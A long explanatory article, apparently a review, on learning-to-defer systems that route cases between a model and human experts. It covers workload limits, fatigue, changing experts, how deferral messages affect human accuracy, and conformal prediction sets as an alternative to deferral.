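| Data | Loss | Smallest team | Largest team | Smallest team, with fix | Largest team, with fix |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ImageNet, 4 to 20 experts | Extra label | 42.7% | 48.0% | 42.1% | 41.3% |
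| ImageNet, 4 to 20 experts | One-vs-all | 45.8% | 66.6% | 42.4% | 42.3% |
| Mouse bone, 2 to 8 experts | Extra label | 15.2% | 16.7% | 15.2% | 13.4% |
| Mouse bone, 2 to 8 experts | One-vs-all | 14.9% | 16.7% | 14.1% | 13.0% |

The shrinking gap can't explain the one-vs-all results, which deteriorated most on ImageNet, because with that loss each label's output is its posterior probability however many experts there are. The results may have deteriorated because all the outputs share a network, which has to model twenty experts as well as the labels.

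The fix also has a drawback, according to *Beyond Augmented-Action Surrogates for Multi-Expert Learning-to-Defer*. When two experts are both right on a case, training raises the model's output for the one it picks and lowers its output for the other. An expert whose output starts slightly lower can therefore fall further behind despite being right. In a simulation that included an expert with a rare specialty, a system trained with the fix never chose this expert on cases that a colleague also got right.

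The paper's alternative separates the two tasks by giving the labels one set of probabilities that add up to 1, as in an ordinary classifier, and each expert an independent yes/no output. This is close to staged training, since the experts' answers affect the classifier only through the layers it shares with the expert outputs. On CIFAR-10 with 32 simulated experts of overlapping skill, this system was right 91.9% of the time, compared with 90.8% for a classifier alone and 85.9% for the system trained with the fix. The gain over the classifier alone is small, but the other methods in that test were less accurate than the classifier.

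### More cases than the best expert can take

In the example, the rule sends all 300 deferred scans to the specialist and none to the radiologist. If the specialist has time to read only 100 scans and the radiologist 200, the clinic can't follow the rule for 200 of them.

The clinic can apply the rule to each scan as it arrives until somebody runs out of time. If the faint scans come first, the specialist reads 100 of them and the radiologist reads the other 100. Nobody who is more accurate than the model on group C has time left, so the model handles that group, and the clinic gets 928 scans right. If the clinic instead looks at all the scans before assigning any, it can give group B to the radiologist and group C to the specialist, and get 941 right.

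The specialist is better than the radiologist on both groups, but her time is better spent on group C. Using the radiologist instead of her on a faint scan gives 0.02 fewer right answers on average, while using the model instead of her on a poor-quality scan gives 0.15 fewer.

A clinic can build such limits into training by adding a penalty for using each expert. The losses that Mao and colleagues study allow this, since they can include a penalty for choosing an expert as well as the expert's errors. Any penalty between 0.02 and 0.15 errors per reading for the specialist, with none for the radiologist, produces the best division here. But if the clinic trains with a penalty of 0.05 and the radiologist is then away for a day, the system sends the specialist 300 scans, three times her limit, because she still does better than the model on both groups after the penalty is added. To keep her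 for group C, the penalty would now have to be between 0.12 and 0.15.

*Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints* therefore sets the limits when the system assigns cases, not when it trains. Its method, from the fraud-detection company Feedzai, has three parts:

1. A classifier estimates the probability that an alert is fraud.
2. A second model takes an alert and an analyst's identity, and estimates the chance that this analyst would judge it correctly. One model covers the whole team, so it needs only one analyst's answer per past alert.
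3. A solver assigns a batch of alerts to the analysts and the classifier.

Let a(i, j) be 1 if case i goes to decision-maker j and 0 otherwise. If all errors cost the same, the solver's task is to

maximise Σ a(i, j) × q_j(x_i),

where each case goes to exactly one decision-maker and no expert j gets more than H_j cases. If errors have different costs, each term also carries a weight for how much a mistake on that case would cost. When an analyst is away, the company sets that person's H_j to 0 and does not have to retrain anything.

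The Feedzai researchers tested this with teams of nine synthetic analysts. Misclassification cost was 8.4% lower on average than with the competing methods, though the difference was small in some scenarios. The synthetic analysts' mistakes depended on many features of each alert, which is more realistic than simulating experts who are perfect on some categories and guess on the rest. But the researchers had no real analysts to compare them with.

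Solving for a whole batch also means cases must wait until the batch is complete. This is easy for scans that a clinic reads overnight, but harder for a card payment that needs an answer within a second.

### Accuracy that falls with workload

A fixed cap does not account for any decline in an expert's accuracy over the day. Suppose the clinic has only its original radiologist, and her accuracy on faint scans falls as she reads more of them.

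| Faint scans, in order | Reader's accuracy | Reader gets right | Model would get right |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 to 100 | 90% | 90 | 80 |
| 101 to 150 | 82% | 41 | 40 |
| 151 to 200 | 66% | 33 | 40 |

If she reads all 200, she gets 164 right, 4 more than the model, so deferring the whole group still looks worthwhile. But she gets fewer of the last 50 right than the model would, so if the clinic stops deferring after 150, its total of right answers rises from 910 to 917. On a day when she is tired enough to average 75% on all 200, deferring the group gives 896 right answers, 10 fewer than leaving everything to the model.

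Fatigue also makes pointless deferrals more harmful. A rule based only on confidence sends her the 100 scans in group C as well. If she reads them first and her accuracy on faint scans stays at 66% from the 151st reading on, the clinic gets only 881 right, 25 fewer than the model alone. She is less accurate than the model on group C, and she spends her most accurate hour on it before she reaches the faint scans.

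Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues (2026), in *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation*, trained a system to take this into account. They model a person's accuracy as a function of n, the number of cases the person has decided so far in the session:

w(n) = w_start + (w_peak − w_start) × (n / n_peak)² up to n_peak, and

w(n) = w_base + (w_peak − w_base) / (1 + e^(k(n − n_mid))) after that.

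The first line describes a warm-up, and the second describes a decline towards a floor, w_base. The middle of the decline is at n_mid, and k sets how steep it is. One of the paper's example curves, for a session of 200 cases, starts at 90% and peaks at 100% after 10 cases. It falls to 85% after 75 cases and to about 72% after 100.

Each deferral lowers the person's accuracy on later cases, so comparing the person's current accuracy with the model's isn't enough. Zhang and colleagues therefore treat the session as a constrained Markov decision process, a standard way of describing a series of choices in which each choice affects the next and the total must stay within limits. At each step the system receives the current case and n. It either answers, which leaves n unchanged, or defers, which raises n by 1. Its reward is 1 for every right answer, whether the model or the person gives it, and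 it learns by reinforcement learning to maximize its total reward over the session.

The person's share of cases has a minimum and a maximum. Training penalises deferral more heavily while the system exceeds the maximum and rewards it more while the system is below the minimum. For a coverage of about 40%, the limits are 55% and 65%.

They compared the system with four methods that assume constant human accuracy. The table shows system accuracy on CIFAR-100, averaged over all coverages, without retraining for each fatigue pattern.

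| Simulated person | Best of the four other methods | Fatigue-aware system |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Stays accurate | 77.3 | 79.7 |
| Tires normally | 71.6 | 76.2 |
| Tires rapidly | 67.5 | 71.7 |

The advantage was larger when the person tired. For the person who stayed accurate, no mix of human and machine decisions beat the better of the two working alone. In the main comparison, which used four image datasets and a wider range of fatigue curves, the advantage was 0.9 to 3.0 points.

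All the people in these experiments were simulated with a simple model. At a given level of fatigue, a person was equally likely to be wrong on every image, so no image was harder than another for a tired person. Every case was equally tiring, and nobody recovered during a session. The fatigue curves in training and testing came from the same formula.

The only check against real behaviour uses a 1997 study of mammogram reading, in which the share of cases that radiologists correctly recalled fell from 78% to 66% over 100 readings. Zhang and colleagues applied this curve to a simulated person labelling images of colon tissue, and their system again did best, but no real reader took part. If the clinic's radiologist lost the same 12 points on faint scans, she would fall from 90% to 78%, just below the model.

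### Experts who come, go or change

Fatigue passes overnight, but an expert's accuracy can also change for good, for example when a new scanner produces images she isn't used to. Suppose she has read 1,000 faint scans with 90% accuracy, and her accuracy then drops to 70%. If the clinic averages over her whole record, it takes another 1,000 readings for her average to fall to the model's 80%, and by then she has made about 100 more mistakes than the model would have. An average over her latest 100 readings would reach 80% after about 50 new ones. But an average over so few readings has a standard error of about 4 points, so the clinic could also see a drop that hasn't happened.

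*Online Learning-to-Defer with Varying Experts* presents a method for settings where the available experts change from case to case. For each case, the system sees which experts are available and either picks a label itself or defers to one of them. It makes some of these choices at random so that it keeps learning. Absent experts don't affect the choice or what the system learns from it. If the system answers a case itself and is wrong, it usually doesn't find out the right label.

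The share of random picks falls over time, to 10% at the thousandth case and 1% at the millionth. These picks include labels as well as experts, so with two labels and two radiologists on duty, about 5% of patients around the thousandth case would get a diagnosis chosen without regard to their scan. A clinic could hardly accept that. It could restrict the random picks to radiologists, but then the proof would no longer apply.

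The proof compares the system only with rules that score each option with a linear formula, and it assumes that one such rule fits every case as well as possible. If no such rule suits the cases, the guarantee is of little use. The upper limit on the system's extra loss also rises with the size of the team. With two labels, it is about five times as large for ten radiologists as for two.

The paper proves a faster rate of learning only under a condition that makes deferral pointless, so a clinic with useful radiologists gets only the slower rate. Each label's score is its posterior probability, and each expert's score is one minus the expected cost of asking that expert. With 10,000 cases, the condition requires one option to have at least 99% of the total score on every case. The label scores add up to 1 and no expert can score more than 1, so an expert can never have more than half of the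 total. The option with 99% must therefore be a label, and the available experts must be wrong almost every time.

The researchers tested the method on 100,000 news articles in four categories, with three simulated experts who were each available only some of the time. Each expert at first knew two categories and guessed on the others, then gradually shifted to knowing a different pair. The system mostly chose experts who were right on the cases it sent them, and its overall accuracy rose as it processed more articles. The researchers set the size of each learning step with a different formula from the one in their proof, so the guarantee doesn't strictly apply to these results.

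## How people decide the cases a machine hands them

Besides tiring an expert, deferral may change how she judges a case, because she knows the model passed it on or because the cases that reach her differ from her usual work. Most evaluations don't measure this effect. Researchers first collect answers on every case from people working without AI, then calculate how the team would have done if those people had answered only the deferred cases. In this setup, the expert's answer h(x, z) depends on the image and her side information, but not on the rejector's decision, any message that comes with the case, or the other cases in her pile.

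Mozannar and colleagues relied on this assumption when they compared training methods on nine tasks with human answers. The clinic's total of 926 right answers also depends on it, because the total uses the radiologist's past accuracy on faint scans.

### Telling people that the model deferred

Bondi, Koster and colleagues (2021), in *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction*, tested the assumption on the task of saying whether a photograph contained an animal. The photographs came from camera traps in the Serengeti, which take a picture when something sets off their sensor. According to recorded answers, a single volunteer was right 96.1% of the time and the model 97.2%. A rule that picked the better of the two for every photograph would have reached 99.4%.

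The researchers chose a rule that deferred the roughly 1% of photographs whose model scores fell in a middle band. On a test set of about 150,000 photographs, the model was right on 97.8% of the ones it kept and 57.7% of the 1,297 it deferred.

They then showed 198 people recruited online 80 deferred photographs, chosen so that the model was right on exactly half. Each person judged 20 photographs under each of four messages, which mentioned the deferral, the model's prediction, both, or neither. They didn't tell the participants that the model had deferred all 80.

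| Message | Prediction hidden | Prediction shown |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Deferral not mentioned | 58.4% | about 56.5% |
| Deferral mentioned | 61.9% | about 59% |

The left column gives the accuracies Bondi and colleagues report, and the right column is calculated from their averages. People were most accurate when told that the model had deferred but not what it had predicted. The photographs were the same throughout, so a simulation using recorded answers would have given the same accuracy in all four cells.

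Bondi and colleagues suggest that people who saw the deferral message expected a hard photograph and concentrated more, but this is a guess because they didn't time the answers. Each participant saw all four message conditions mixed together, so people may instead have assumed the model was confident about photographs with no message and looked at them less carefully. A group working without any AI could have separated these two explanations, but the experiment didn't include one.

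The evidence on why showing the prediction did harm is better. People and the model tended to make mistakes on the same photographs. About 34% of people disagreed with the model before seeing its answer when it was right, compared with about half when it was wrong. Showing the prediction raised accuracy by 5.1 points on photographs the model got right and lowered it by 8.7 points on those it got wrong. In both cases, the prediction won over a net one in six of the people who would otherwise have disagreed.

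At these rates, showing the prediction helps only if the model is right on more than about 63% of the deferred photographs, and it was right on 57.7%. A model that defers the cases it is least sure of will often be below 63%, so its guess is most likely to mislead on the cases a person receives.

For the Serengeti photographs, the choice of message hardly affects the whole system's accuracy, because a gain of 3.5 points on 1,297 photographs is about 45 more right answers out of 150,000. In the invented clinic, which defers a fifth of its scans, the same improvement would mean 7 more scans read correctly, about a third of what deferral gains. But it isn't safe to assume the same improvement there, because Bondi and colleagues don't expect their results to hold for other datasets or for people with more expertise. Two specialists who took the same survey also did better when they knew of the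 deferral, though their results differed in other ways.

### Clinicians and withheld predictions

In *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025) ran a preregistered study with 259 clinicians from nine US states, fixing their hypotheses and analysis before collecting data. The clinicians read descriptions of real patients with acute respiratory failure. Its three common causes are pneumonia, which is treated with antibiotics, heart failure, which is treated with diuretics, and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease, which is treated with steroids. A patient can have any combination of the three, so each case requires three decisions.

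Each clinician judged three patients without AI and then six with it. For three of those six, the model had made at least one prediction that the researchers had marked as harmful. The researchers randomly assigned 125 clinicians to see every prediction and 134 to see the message "the model defers to you" in place of the harmful ones. Clinicians in both groups made every decision, so strictly speaking the system withheld advice rather than deferring decisions. *Should I stay or should I show?* studies this arrangement. When the system withheld a prediction, though, the clinician was in the same position as an expert who receives a deferred case.

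The table covers only the conditions with harmful predictions. It shows missed treatments as a share of the conditions that needed treatment, and unneeded treatments as a share of those that didn't.

| Measure | No AI | Harmful predictions shown | Harmful predictions withheld |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Right treatment decisions | 62% | 50% | 55% |
| Unneeded treatments | 40% | 55% | 41% |
| Missed treatments | 31% | 41% | 42% |
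| Right diagnoses | 63% | 53% | 62% |
| False diagnoses | 28% | 44% | 21% |
| Missed diagnoses | 39% | 44% | 46% |

Clinicians who saw the wrong predictions followed them often enough that their treatment accuracy fell by 12 points. Withholding the predictions recovered 5 of those points. The remaining gap from unaided accuracy was not statistically significant, but the rise in missed treatments from 31% to 42% was. Jabbour and colleagues note that for this illness, failing to treat may do more harm than treating unnecessarily.

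Diagnostic accuracy, the preregistered main outcome, recovered almost completely, at 62% compared with 63%. Missed diagnoses rose by 7 points, but not significantly. The evidence against the assumption of unchanged behaviour therefore comes mainly from the treatment decisions, where the total fell only slightly but the kind of error changed.

Prior experience with decision-support tools seemed to matter. Among the 78 clinicians who had used one in their practice, treatment accuracy with withheld predictions returned to its unaided level of 61%, and missed treatments were 37%, against 35% unaided. Among the 181 who hadn't, accuracy recovered only 3 of the 12 points it had lost, and missed treatments rose from 30% to 43%. The study was too small to test these differences. The experienced clinicians were also older and more often physicians, either of which could explain the result.

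The system also chose which predictions to withhold far better than a deployed one could, because Jabbour and colleagues used the known diagnoses to find the model's wrong predictions. They then mixed in a few correct ones, so that about 11% of the 28 withheld predictions were correct. In the Serengeti test, where the rule used only the model's score, about 58% were correct. Correct predictions can help clinicians, who made the right treatment decision 81% to 83% of the time when they saw mostly correct predictions, compared with 76% on the same conditions without AI. If their accuracy fell to 76% whenever the system withheld a correct prediction, they would lose 5 to 7 percentage points on those cases and gain 5 on cases where it withheld a wrong one. Withholding would then do more harm than good if 58% of the withheld predictions were correct, as in the Serengeti test.

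### Why the answers change

Clinicians may have missed treatments because they took a withheld prediction as a sign that the patient didn't have the condition. If the model predicts heart failure and gives no prediction for pneumonia, pneumonia may seem less likely. Before continuing, clinicians in the withheld group had to confirm that the model "may or may not believe the patient has the condition", but doing so doesn't prove that they kept this in mind afterwards. The diagnoses fit this explanation well, because clinicians made fewer false diagnoses with predictions withheld than they did unaided and missed more true ones, as people do when they lean towards "no". The treatments fit less well, because unneeded treatments should also have fallen below the unaided rate, but they only returned to it.

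Jabbour and colleagues add that the predictions still on display may have drawn attention to the conditions they named. That could not have happened in the Serengeti test, where each photograph had one question and the model either answered it or didn't. This difference would explain why the deferral message did harm in one experiment and helped in the other.

The clinicians always saw the unaided cases first in the survey, and missed treatments then rose by about as much when the system showed its harmful predictions as when it withheld them. Part of the rise may therefore come from something both groups shared, such as being further into the survey. On the conditions where the model was mostly right, missed treatments fell slightly in both groups. This is evidence against a general drift towards treating less, although the right predictions may have hidden such a drift.

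It is harder to establish whether clinicians changed how much effort they made. Those with withheld predictions rated the cases as more difficult, at 1.27 on a scale from 1 to 4, compared with 1.17 without AI. Their median time for the whole survey, which included an extra question, was 20 minutes, compared with 19 for the group that saw everything, so any extra effort added little time.

Hemmer, Westphal and colleagues (2023), in *Human-AI Collaboration*, had 196 people classify distorted photographs. One group received a random selection. Two other groups received photographs that a model had selected because its predictions showed people would do better on them than it would, and only one of these groups knew about the model. Both were more accurate and more satisfied than the group with random photographs. Their higher accuracy doesn't show that they worked better, since the model had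 picked photographs that suited them. But knowing about the model made no difference, which supports the assumption that people decide a case equally well whether or not they know a model handed it to them.

In experiments with 902 people, Fügener, Grahl and colleagues (2019) found that an image classifier did better when it could hand images to people to classify live than when it worked alone, even if those people were not very good at the task (*Cognitive challenges in human-AI collaboration*).

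A third explanation is the mix of cases. Pesenti, Teso and colleagues (2026), in *Too Much of the Same*, asked 226 people to sort 150 galaxy images into smooth and non-smooth. All the images came from one pool that a deferral method had left to people, and only the proportions differed between groups.

| Images in the pile | Accuracy on smooth galaxies | Accuracy on non-smooth galaxies | Overall |
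| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 50% smooth | 72% | about 78% | 75% |
| 90% smooth | 62% | 86% | 65% |
| 10% smooth | 79% | about 65% | 66% |

People were worse on whichever kind of case dominated their pile, the opposite of a well-known effect in airport security and breast screening, where people miss targets because they are rare. (The two approximate figures were calculated from the others.) Pesenti and colleagues think their participants expected a roughly even mix and began to doubt themselves after giving the same answer many times in a row. In the two groups with lopsided piles, a change of answer was more likely to be wrong the longer the run of identical answers before it, though this analysis was exploratory. The participants also got no feedback and had no reason to expect a lopsided pile, whereas a radiologist knows that most of her patients are healthy.

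It is also unclear how often deferral produces piles this lopsided. The researchers got 90% of one class in the deferred galaxies only by removing most of that class from the training data. They did not alter the chest X-ray data, where about 3% of the training images showed a collapsed lung. With a tenth of all cases deferred, three methods deferred 38% to 48% of the collapsed lungs. If 32 of 1,000 patients had a collapsed lung, the 100 deferred cases would include 12 to 15 of them. That pile would be less lopsided than the radiologist's normal work, and neither the galaxy result nor the older research on rare targets gives a reason to expect her to do worse on it.

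### What a designer should measure

The clinic needs to know how accurate the radiologist is on deferred scans when she sees the actual deferral message, with her missed diseases and false alarms counted separately. Suppose half of the 200 faint scans show disease, and she misses 10 of those 100 and raises 10 false alarms among the rest. The model misses 20 and raises 20 false alarms on the same scans. Suppose also that the message "the model defers to you" makes her miss 11 more. This matches the percentage-point rise in the clinicians' missed treatments, a figure borrowed from a different task only for illustration.

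| Who decides the faint scans | Missed diseases | False alarms | Right answers | Cost if a miss counts as 10 false alarms |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Model | 20 | 20 | 160 | 220 |
| Reader, as before | 10 | 10 | 180 | 110 |
| Reader, with the message | 21 | 10 | 169 | 220 |

Deferral still improves accuracy, but she now gets only 9 more cases right than the model would, instead of 20. She also misses one more sick patient than the model would, so if a miss counts ten times as much as a false alarm, deferral gains nothing.

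The clinic can measure the effect of deferral by storing the model's answer on each deferred scan without showing it to the radiologist. When the diagnoses arrive, it counts the scans that only she got right and those that only the model got right. Palomba, Pugnana and colleagues (2024), in *A Causal Framework for Evaluating Deferring Systems*, show that the effect of deferring each individual case can be identified when both answers are available. If the clinic has only the radiologist's answers on deferred scans, they recommend comparing cases on either side of the deferral threshold. With a threshold of 85%, scans at 84% and 86% confidence are nearly alike, but the radiologist decides the first and the model decides the second. If accuracy is 91% just below the threshold and 86% just above it, deferral adds about 5 percentage points there. The comparison doesn't measure the effect on scans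 at 60%, where the radiologist may do much better or much worse.

Neither comparison isolates the effect of the message. To measure it, the clinic could attach the message to a random half of the deferred scans and present the rest as ordinary work. Distinguishing a 10% rate of missed disease from a 21% rate with reasonable confidence would take about 170 sick patients in each half, so a small clinic might need years. Recording how long she takes over each scan would take little work and would provide the evidence on effort that Bondi and colleagues lacked.

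The designer can also change what the person sees. Pesenti and colleagues suggest telling people that the deferred cases may be unevenly mixed. Showing advice only in some cases can help when the system knows more about the person's own view. *Should I stay or should I show?* describes a study in which Noti and Chen (2023) asked people for a first estimate of a defendant's risk, then showed them the algorithm's score only when the researchers predicted it would be more accurate than that estimate. People made better predictions this way than when they always saw the score.

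### Updating the estimate of the expert

The radiologist made her old readings without the system, so the clinic should give them less weight once deferral starts, as it would after any lasting change in her accuracy. If she got 90% of 1,000 earlier faint scans right and 84 of the first 100 deferred ones, counting the old record as only 20 readings gives an estimated accuracy of 85%, while counting every reading equally gives 89.5%. The right weight depends on how much the clinic thinks deferral may have changed her work, and the experiments above are only a rough guide to the size of that change.

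*Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick, 2026) has the rejector itself adjust to changes in the expert's accuracy. Along with each image, the rejector receives the expert's latest known result, which is either right or wrong. Results exist only for deferred cases, so between deferrals the rejector keeps using the last one. In a test on photographs, the accuracy of simulated experts changed over time to match that of three real annotators, and the system was 0.9 to 3.3 points more accurate than one that ignored time. Delivering the results only every ten photographs lowered accuracy by at most 0.2 points, and never delivering them lowered it by at most 0.4.

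The results mattered so little because the rejector had learned the pattern of each expert's accuracy in training. A change caused by deferral can't appear in training data that people produced before the system existed, so the results would be the only sign of it. When Mou and colleagues added a temporary 15-point drop that the training data didn't contain, having the results improved accuracy by only 0.58 points for the annotator with the sharpest natural decline. A single result is weak evidence of a reader's accuracy, since a reader who is right 75% of the time and one who is right 90% of the time both get most scans right.

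If the clinic responds to the 85% by deferring fewer scans, her accuracy on the new mix of scans may not be 85%. The estimate therefore applies to one deferral rule and one message, and the clinic should rely on it less each time it changes either. An employer could also use a running record of her mistakes to monitor her. Mou and colleagues would use such records only to decide which cases to defer, and would let the expert override the model when it takes over more of the cases.

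## Offering a set of answers instead of deferring

When a system defers a case, the person either starts from nothing or sees the model's single best guess. On the Serengeti photographs, that guess did more harm than good. The system could instead give the person a prediction set, a list of labels that includes the correct one at a chosen rate. For example, a model that can't tell eczema from psoriasis but has ruled out ringworm can list the first two and leave the choice to a doctor.

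### Building the set

The usual way to build such a list is split conformal prediction. Like the guaranteed threshold for abstention, it works with any trained classifier and a batch of held-out labelled cases. *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* (Hullman, Wu and colleagues, 2025) uses the example of a doctor who assesses photographs of patients' skin remotely. Suppose her model gives a probability to each of six conditions, and her clinic has 99 photographs with confirmed diagnoses. The clinic chooses an error level, α, of 10%, so the list should miss the true diagnosis in at most one case in ten.

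1. Score each of the 99 photographs by subtracting from 1 the probability that the model gave to the true diagnosis. If the model gave it 95%, the score is 0.05. If the model gave it 10%, the score is 0.9.
2. Sort the scores and find the threshold. With n cases, it is the score in position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up. Here that is 100 × 0.9, so the threshold is the 90th smallest score. Suppose it is 0.85.
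3. For each new photograph, score every condition in the same way and list those that score 0.85 or less. These are the conditions with a probability of at least 15%.

If a patient's photograph gets 92% for eczema, the list contains only eczema. If it gets 45% for eczema, 30% for psoriasis, 20% for ringworm and 5% for everything else, the list contains the three named conditions.

To see why this works, suppose the clinic also knew the new patient's diagnosis and scored it, which would make 100 scores. If nothing sets the new patient apart from the other 99, her score is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100. It has a 90% chance of being among the 90 smallest, and then it is no higher than the threshold. The clinic doesn't know which condition is the true one, but it lists every condition that passes, so the list contains the true one 90% of the time. In general,

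P(the set contains the true label) ≥ 1 − α.

Set coverage is the probability that the list contains the correct label. Its guarantee applies across all cases, while the guarantee for abstention applies only to those the model answers. It holds even for a bad model, though the lists are longer. The system also needs enough labelled cases to produce useful lists. With 99 of them, an error level below 1% forces it to list every label.

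The argument requires the cases to be exchangeable, meaning that the order in which the old and new cases arrived carries no information. A new camera would void the guarantee, just as the new scanner voided the guarantee for abstention.

The 90% is also an average over patients. Suppose the lists contain the true diagnosis for 95% of 900 patients with sharp photographs and for 45% of 100 patients with blurred ones. The average is 90%, as guaranteed, but the lists miss the true diagnosis for more than half of the patients with blurred photographs. Hullman and colleagues note that applied papers sometimes call the guarantee "personalized" anyway. No method can guarantee the rate for each case without assumptions about the data. The clinic can set a separate threshold for each group it names in advance, which takes as many labelled cases as it does for abstention.

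The guarantee is also an average over batches of labelled cases. With a particular batch of 99 cases, the true set coverage could easily be 87% or 93%. With 9,999 cases, it would typically be within 0.3 points of 90%.

### A graded choice

The length of the list reflects how unsure the model is. A list of one label amounts to an answer, and a list of every label amounts to deferring the case without advice. *Evaluating the Utility of Conformal Prediction Sets for AI-Advised Image Labeling* (Zhang, Chatzimparmpas and colleagues, 2024) built such lists for 25,000 photographs, with 1,000 possible labels and an error level of 5%.

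| Labels in the set | Share of photographs | Set coverage |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 or 1 | 55.9% | 96.1% |
| 2 to 15 | 27.4% | 94.6% |
| 16 to 30 | 6.3% | 97.8% |
| More than 30 | 10.4% | 97.4% |

A deferral rule has to pick one cutoff in this table. If the model offers sets instead, a person who gets a photograph from the second row has at most 15 labels to consider rather than 1,000.

With only two labels, this gradation disappears. If the invented clinic applies the method to its 1,000 scans at an error level of 10%, every list has one answer. At 6%, the poor-quality scans of group C get both answers, and at 5% the faint scans of group B do too. A confidence-only rule would likewise defer group C at one threshold and both groups at another. A list of "disease, no disease" shows the radiologist only that the model is unsure, and the model's estimate of 80% would be more useful to her. The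 lists also don't depend on her accuracy, so no error level singles out group B, the only group worth sending to her.

### Leaving the person free to choose

The simplest way to use a set is as advice that the person may ignore. Cresswell, Sui and colleagues (2024), in *Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making*, tested this in a preregistered randomised trial with 450 paid participants. The three tasks were naming an object in a photograph that appeared for 0.22 seconds, picking the emotion in a Reddit comment, and deciding what kind of thing a name in a sentence refers to. On each task, 50 people had no help, 50 always saw the model's three likeliest labels, and 50 saw a conformal set. The researchers chose the error level so that both kinds of list contained the right label about equally often, and they told participants how often that was.

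| Task | Possible labels | Model's best answer is right | Average conformal set | Set coverage | Effect size, conformal against three-label lists |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Objects | 20 | 83.3% | 1.68 labels | 94.1% | 0.5 |
| Emotions | 10 | 67.2% | 2.49 labels | 91.8% | 0.4 |
| Names | 10 | 91.1% | 1.82 labels | 98.2% | 0.7 |

The effect size is the difference in average accuracy divided by the typical spread between participants. People given conformal sets were significantly more accurate than people given three-label lists on all three tasks. On emotions, for example, they were right 59.1% of the time, compared with 55.4% for people given the lists.

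The sets helped most when they contained a single label. Cresswell and colleagues repeated the emotion task with a less efficient method that produced sets averaging 2.77 labels instead of 2.49. Accuracy fell to 56.9%, mainly because fewer sets had only one label. Much of the benefit may therefore come from seeing the model's answer by itself when the model is confident. The trial can't settle this, because no group saw the model's best answer on every case.

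On emotions and names, the model alone was also more accurate than people with any kind of help. The emotion sets contained the right label about 92% of the time, so people saw the right label and chose another on at least a third of the comments.

Zhang and colleagues did include a group that saw only the model's best answer. They assigned 150 people to each of four displays and asked each person to label 16 photographs, four ordinary and 12 corrupted with effects such as blur, snow or frost. Participants could choose any of the 1,000 labels. They were right 41% of the time with no prediction, 63% with the model's best answer, 64% with its ten likeliest answers and 66% with a conformal set. The model's best answer was right on about 58% of these photographs, so people with any of the three kinds of help did better than people or the model alone.

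The overall figures don't show the large differences between kinds of photograph. A photograph counted as hard if the model gave a low probability to the correct label.

| Photographs | Average set | Best answer shown | Ten answers shown | Conformal set shown |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary, hard, shorter sets | 8.0 labels | 55.6% | 64.5% | 74.2% |
| Corrupted, easy | 16.6 labels | 89.6% | 85.7% | 79.5% |
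| Corrupted, hard, shorter sets | 30.1 labels | 16.9% | 36.3% | 45.1% |
| Corrupted, hard, longer sets | 90.8 labels | 40.9% | 30.1% | 51.1% |

On easy photographs, one confident answer was better than a list. On hard ones, the sets did best, but unlike Cresswell's trial, this comparison didn't use sets with equal coverage. The sets for the hard corrupted photographs contained the right label 90% of the time, although corruption had removed the coverage guarantee. The ten-answer lists contained it 60% of the time in the third row and 20% in the fourth. The groups' results also overlapped considerably on the ordinary hard photographs.

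People who saw no prediction correctly labeled 23.6% of the photographs in the third row and 52.2% of those in the fourth. A set of about 30 labels nearly doubled their accuracy, but a set of about 91 did not improve it. Showing the model's best answer lowered accuracy in both rows, by 7 and 11 points, as it had on the Serengeti photographs.

### Making the person choose from the set

A system can also forbid answers outside the set. Straitouri, Wang and colleagues (2022) proposed this in *Improving Expert Predictions with Conformal Prediction* and tested it in simulations. Aircraft already have similar systems that automatically stop pilots from taking certain actions.

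The person is certain to be wrong if the set lacks the right label, but has fewer wrong labels to choose from if the set contains it. System accuracy is therefore the set coverage multiplied by the person's accuracy when the set contains the right label. Raising the error level makes the sets smaller but more likely to exclude the right label. The best level depends on the person, as these invented figures for two readers show.

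| Error level | Weaker reader's accuracy when the set contains the answer | Weaker reader overall | Stronger reader's accuracy when the set contains the answer | Stronger reader overall |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1% | 80% | 79.2% | 94% | 93.1% |
| 5% | 90% | 85.5% | 96% | 91.2% |
| 15% | 97% | 82.5% | 99% | 84.2% |

The weaker reader does best at 5%, because she gains more from the shorter lists than she loses when they leave out the answer. The stronger reader needs less help, so she does best with long lists that almost never leave out the answer.

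The 2022 system found the best error level by assuming a formula for how experts choose from a list. Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez (2023), in *Designing Decision Support Systems Using Counterfactual Prediction Sets*, replaced the formula with trial and error on real answers. With 120 labelled cases, there are only 120 different thresholds and so 120 error levels to compare. Testing each one separately would take many answers, but they needed fewer by assuming that a person who picks the right label from a long list would also have picked it from any shorter list that contained it.

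Suppose a doctor picks the right condition from a list of five. Under this assumption, she would also have been right at every higher error level whose shorter list still included that condition, and wrong at any level whose list left it out. If she picks a wrong condition from a list that includes the right one, she would also have been wrong with any longer list. If the system starts with the middle level, one answer therefore settles at least half of the levels, and about seven answers give a result for all 120. The system repeats this and drops any level that is clearly worse than another.

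The researchers can't check the assumption directly, because nobody can judge the same photograph afresh with two different lists. But they found that people were more accurate with smaller sets on average, unless the photographs were very easy. When they scrambled the answers to break the assumption for every photograph, the level the search found gave accuracy only 3.8% below the best. The search needs the true label after each case, which a clinic may not get for months.

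Their experiment compared a strict system, which allowed only labels from the set, with a lenient one that added an "Other" option. It used the noisy photographs on which Mozannar and colleagues had compared deferral methods, at the second-highest noise level, with 16 possible labels. In total, 2,751 people gave 194,407 answers. People working alone were right 76.0% of the time, and the classifier 84.8%. People were more accurate with the strict system than with the lenient one at every competitive error level. At very high error levels, both systems were the same as no help, because many sets were empty and people could then choose any label.

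Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez explain the result by noting that, in the lenient system, people gave fewer correct answers when the set lacked the right label than wrong answers when the set contained it. This count is weaker evidence than it looks, because the wrong answers can include labels picked from inside the set, which the strict system doesn't prevent. The comparison of overall accuracy is more convincing, but it covers one task, and the participants were online workers. A doctor might be better at judging when to choose a label outside the set.

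### What the restriction costs

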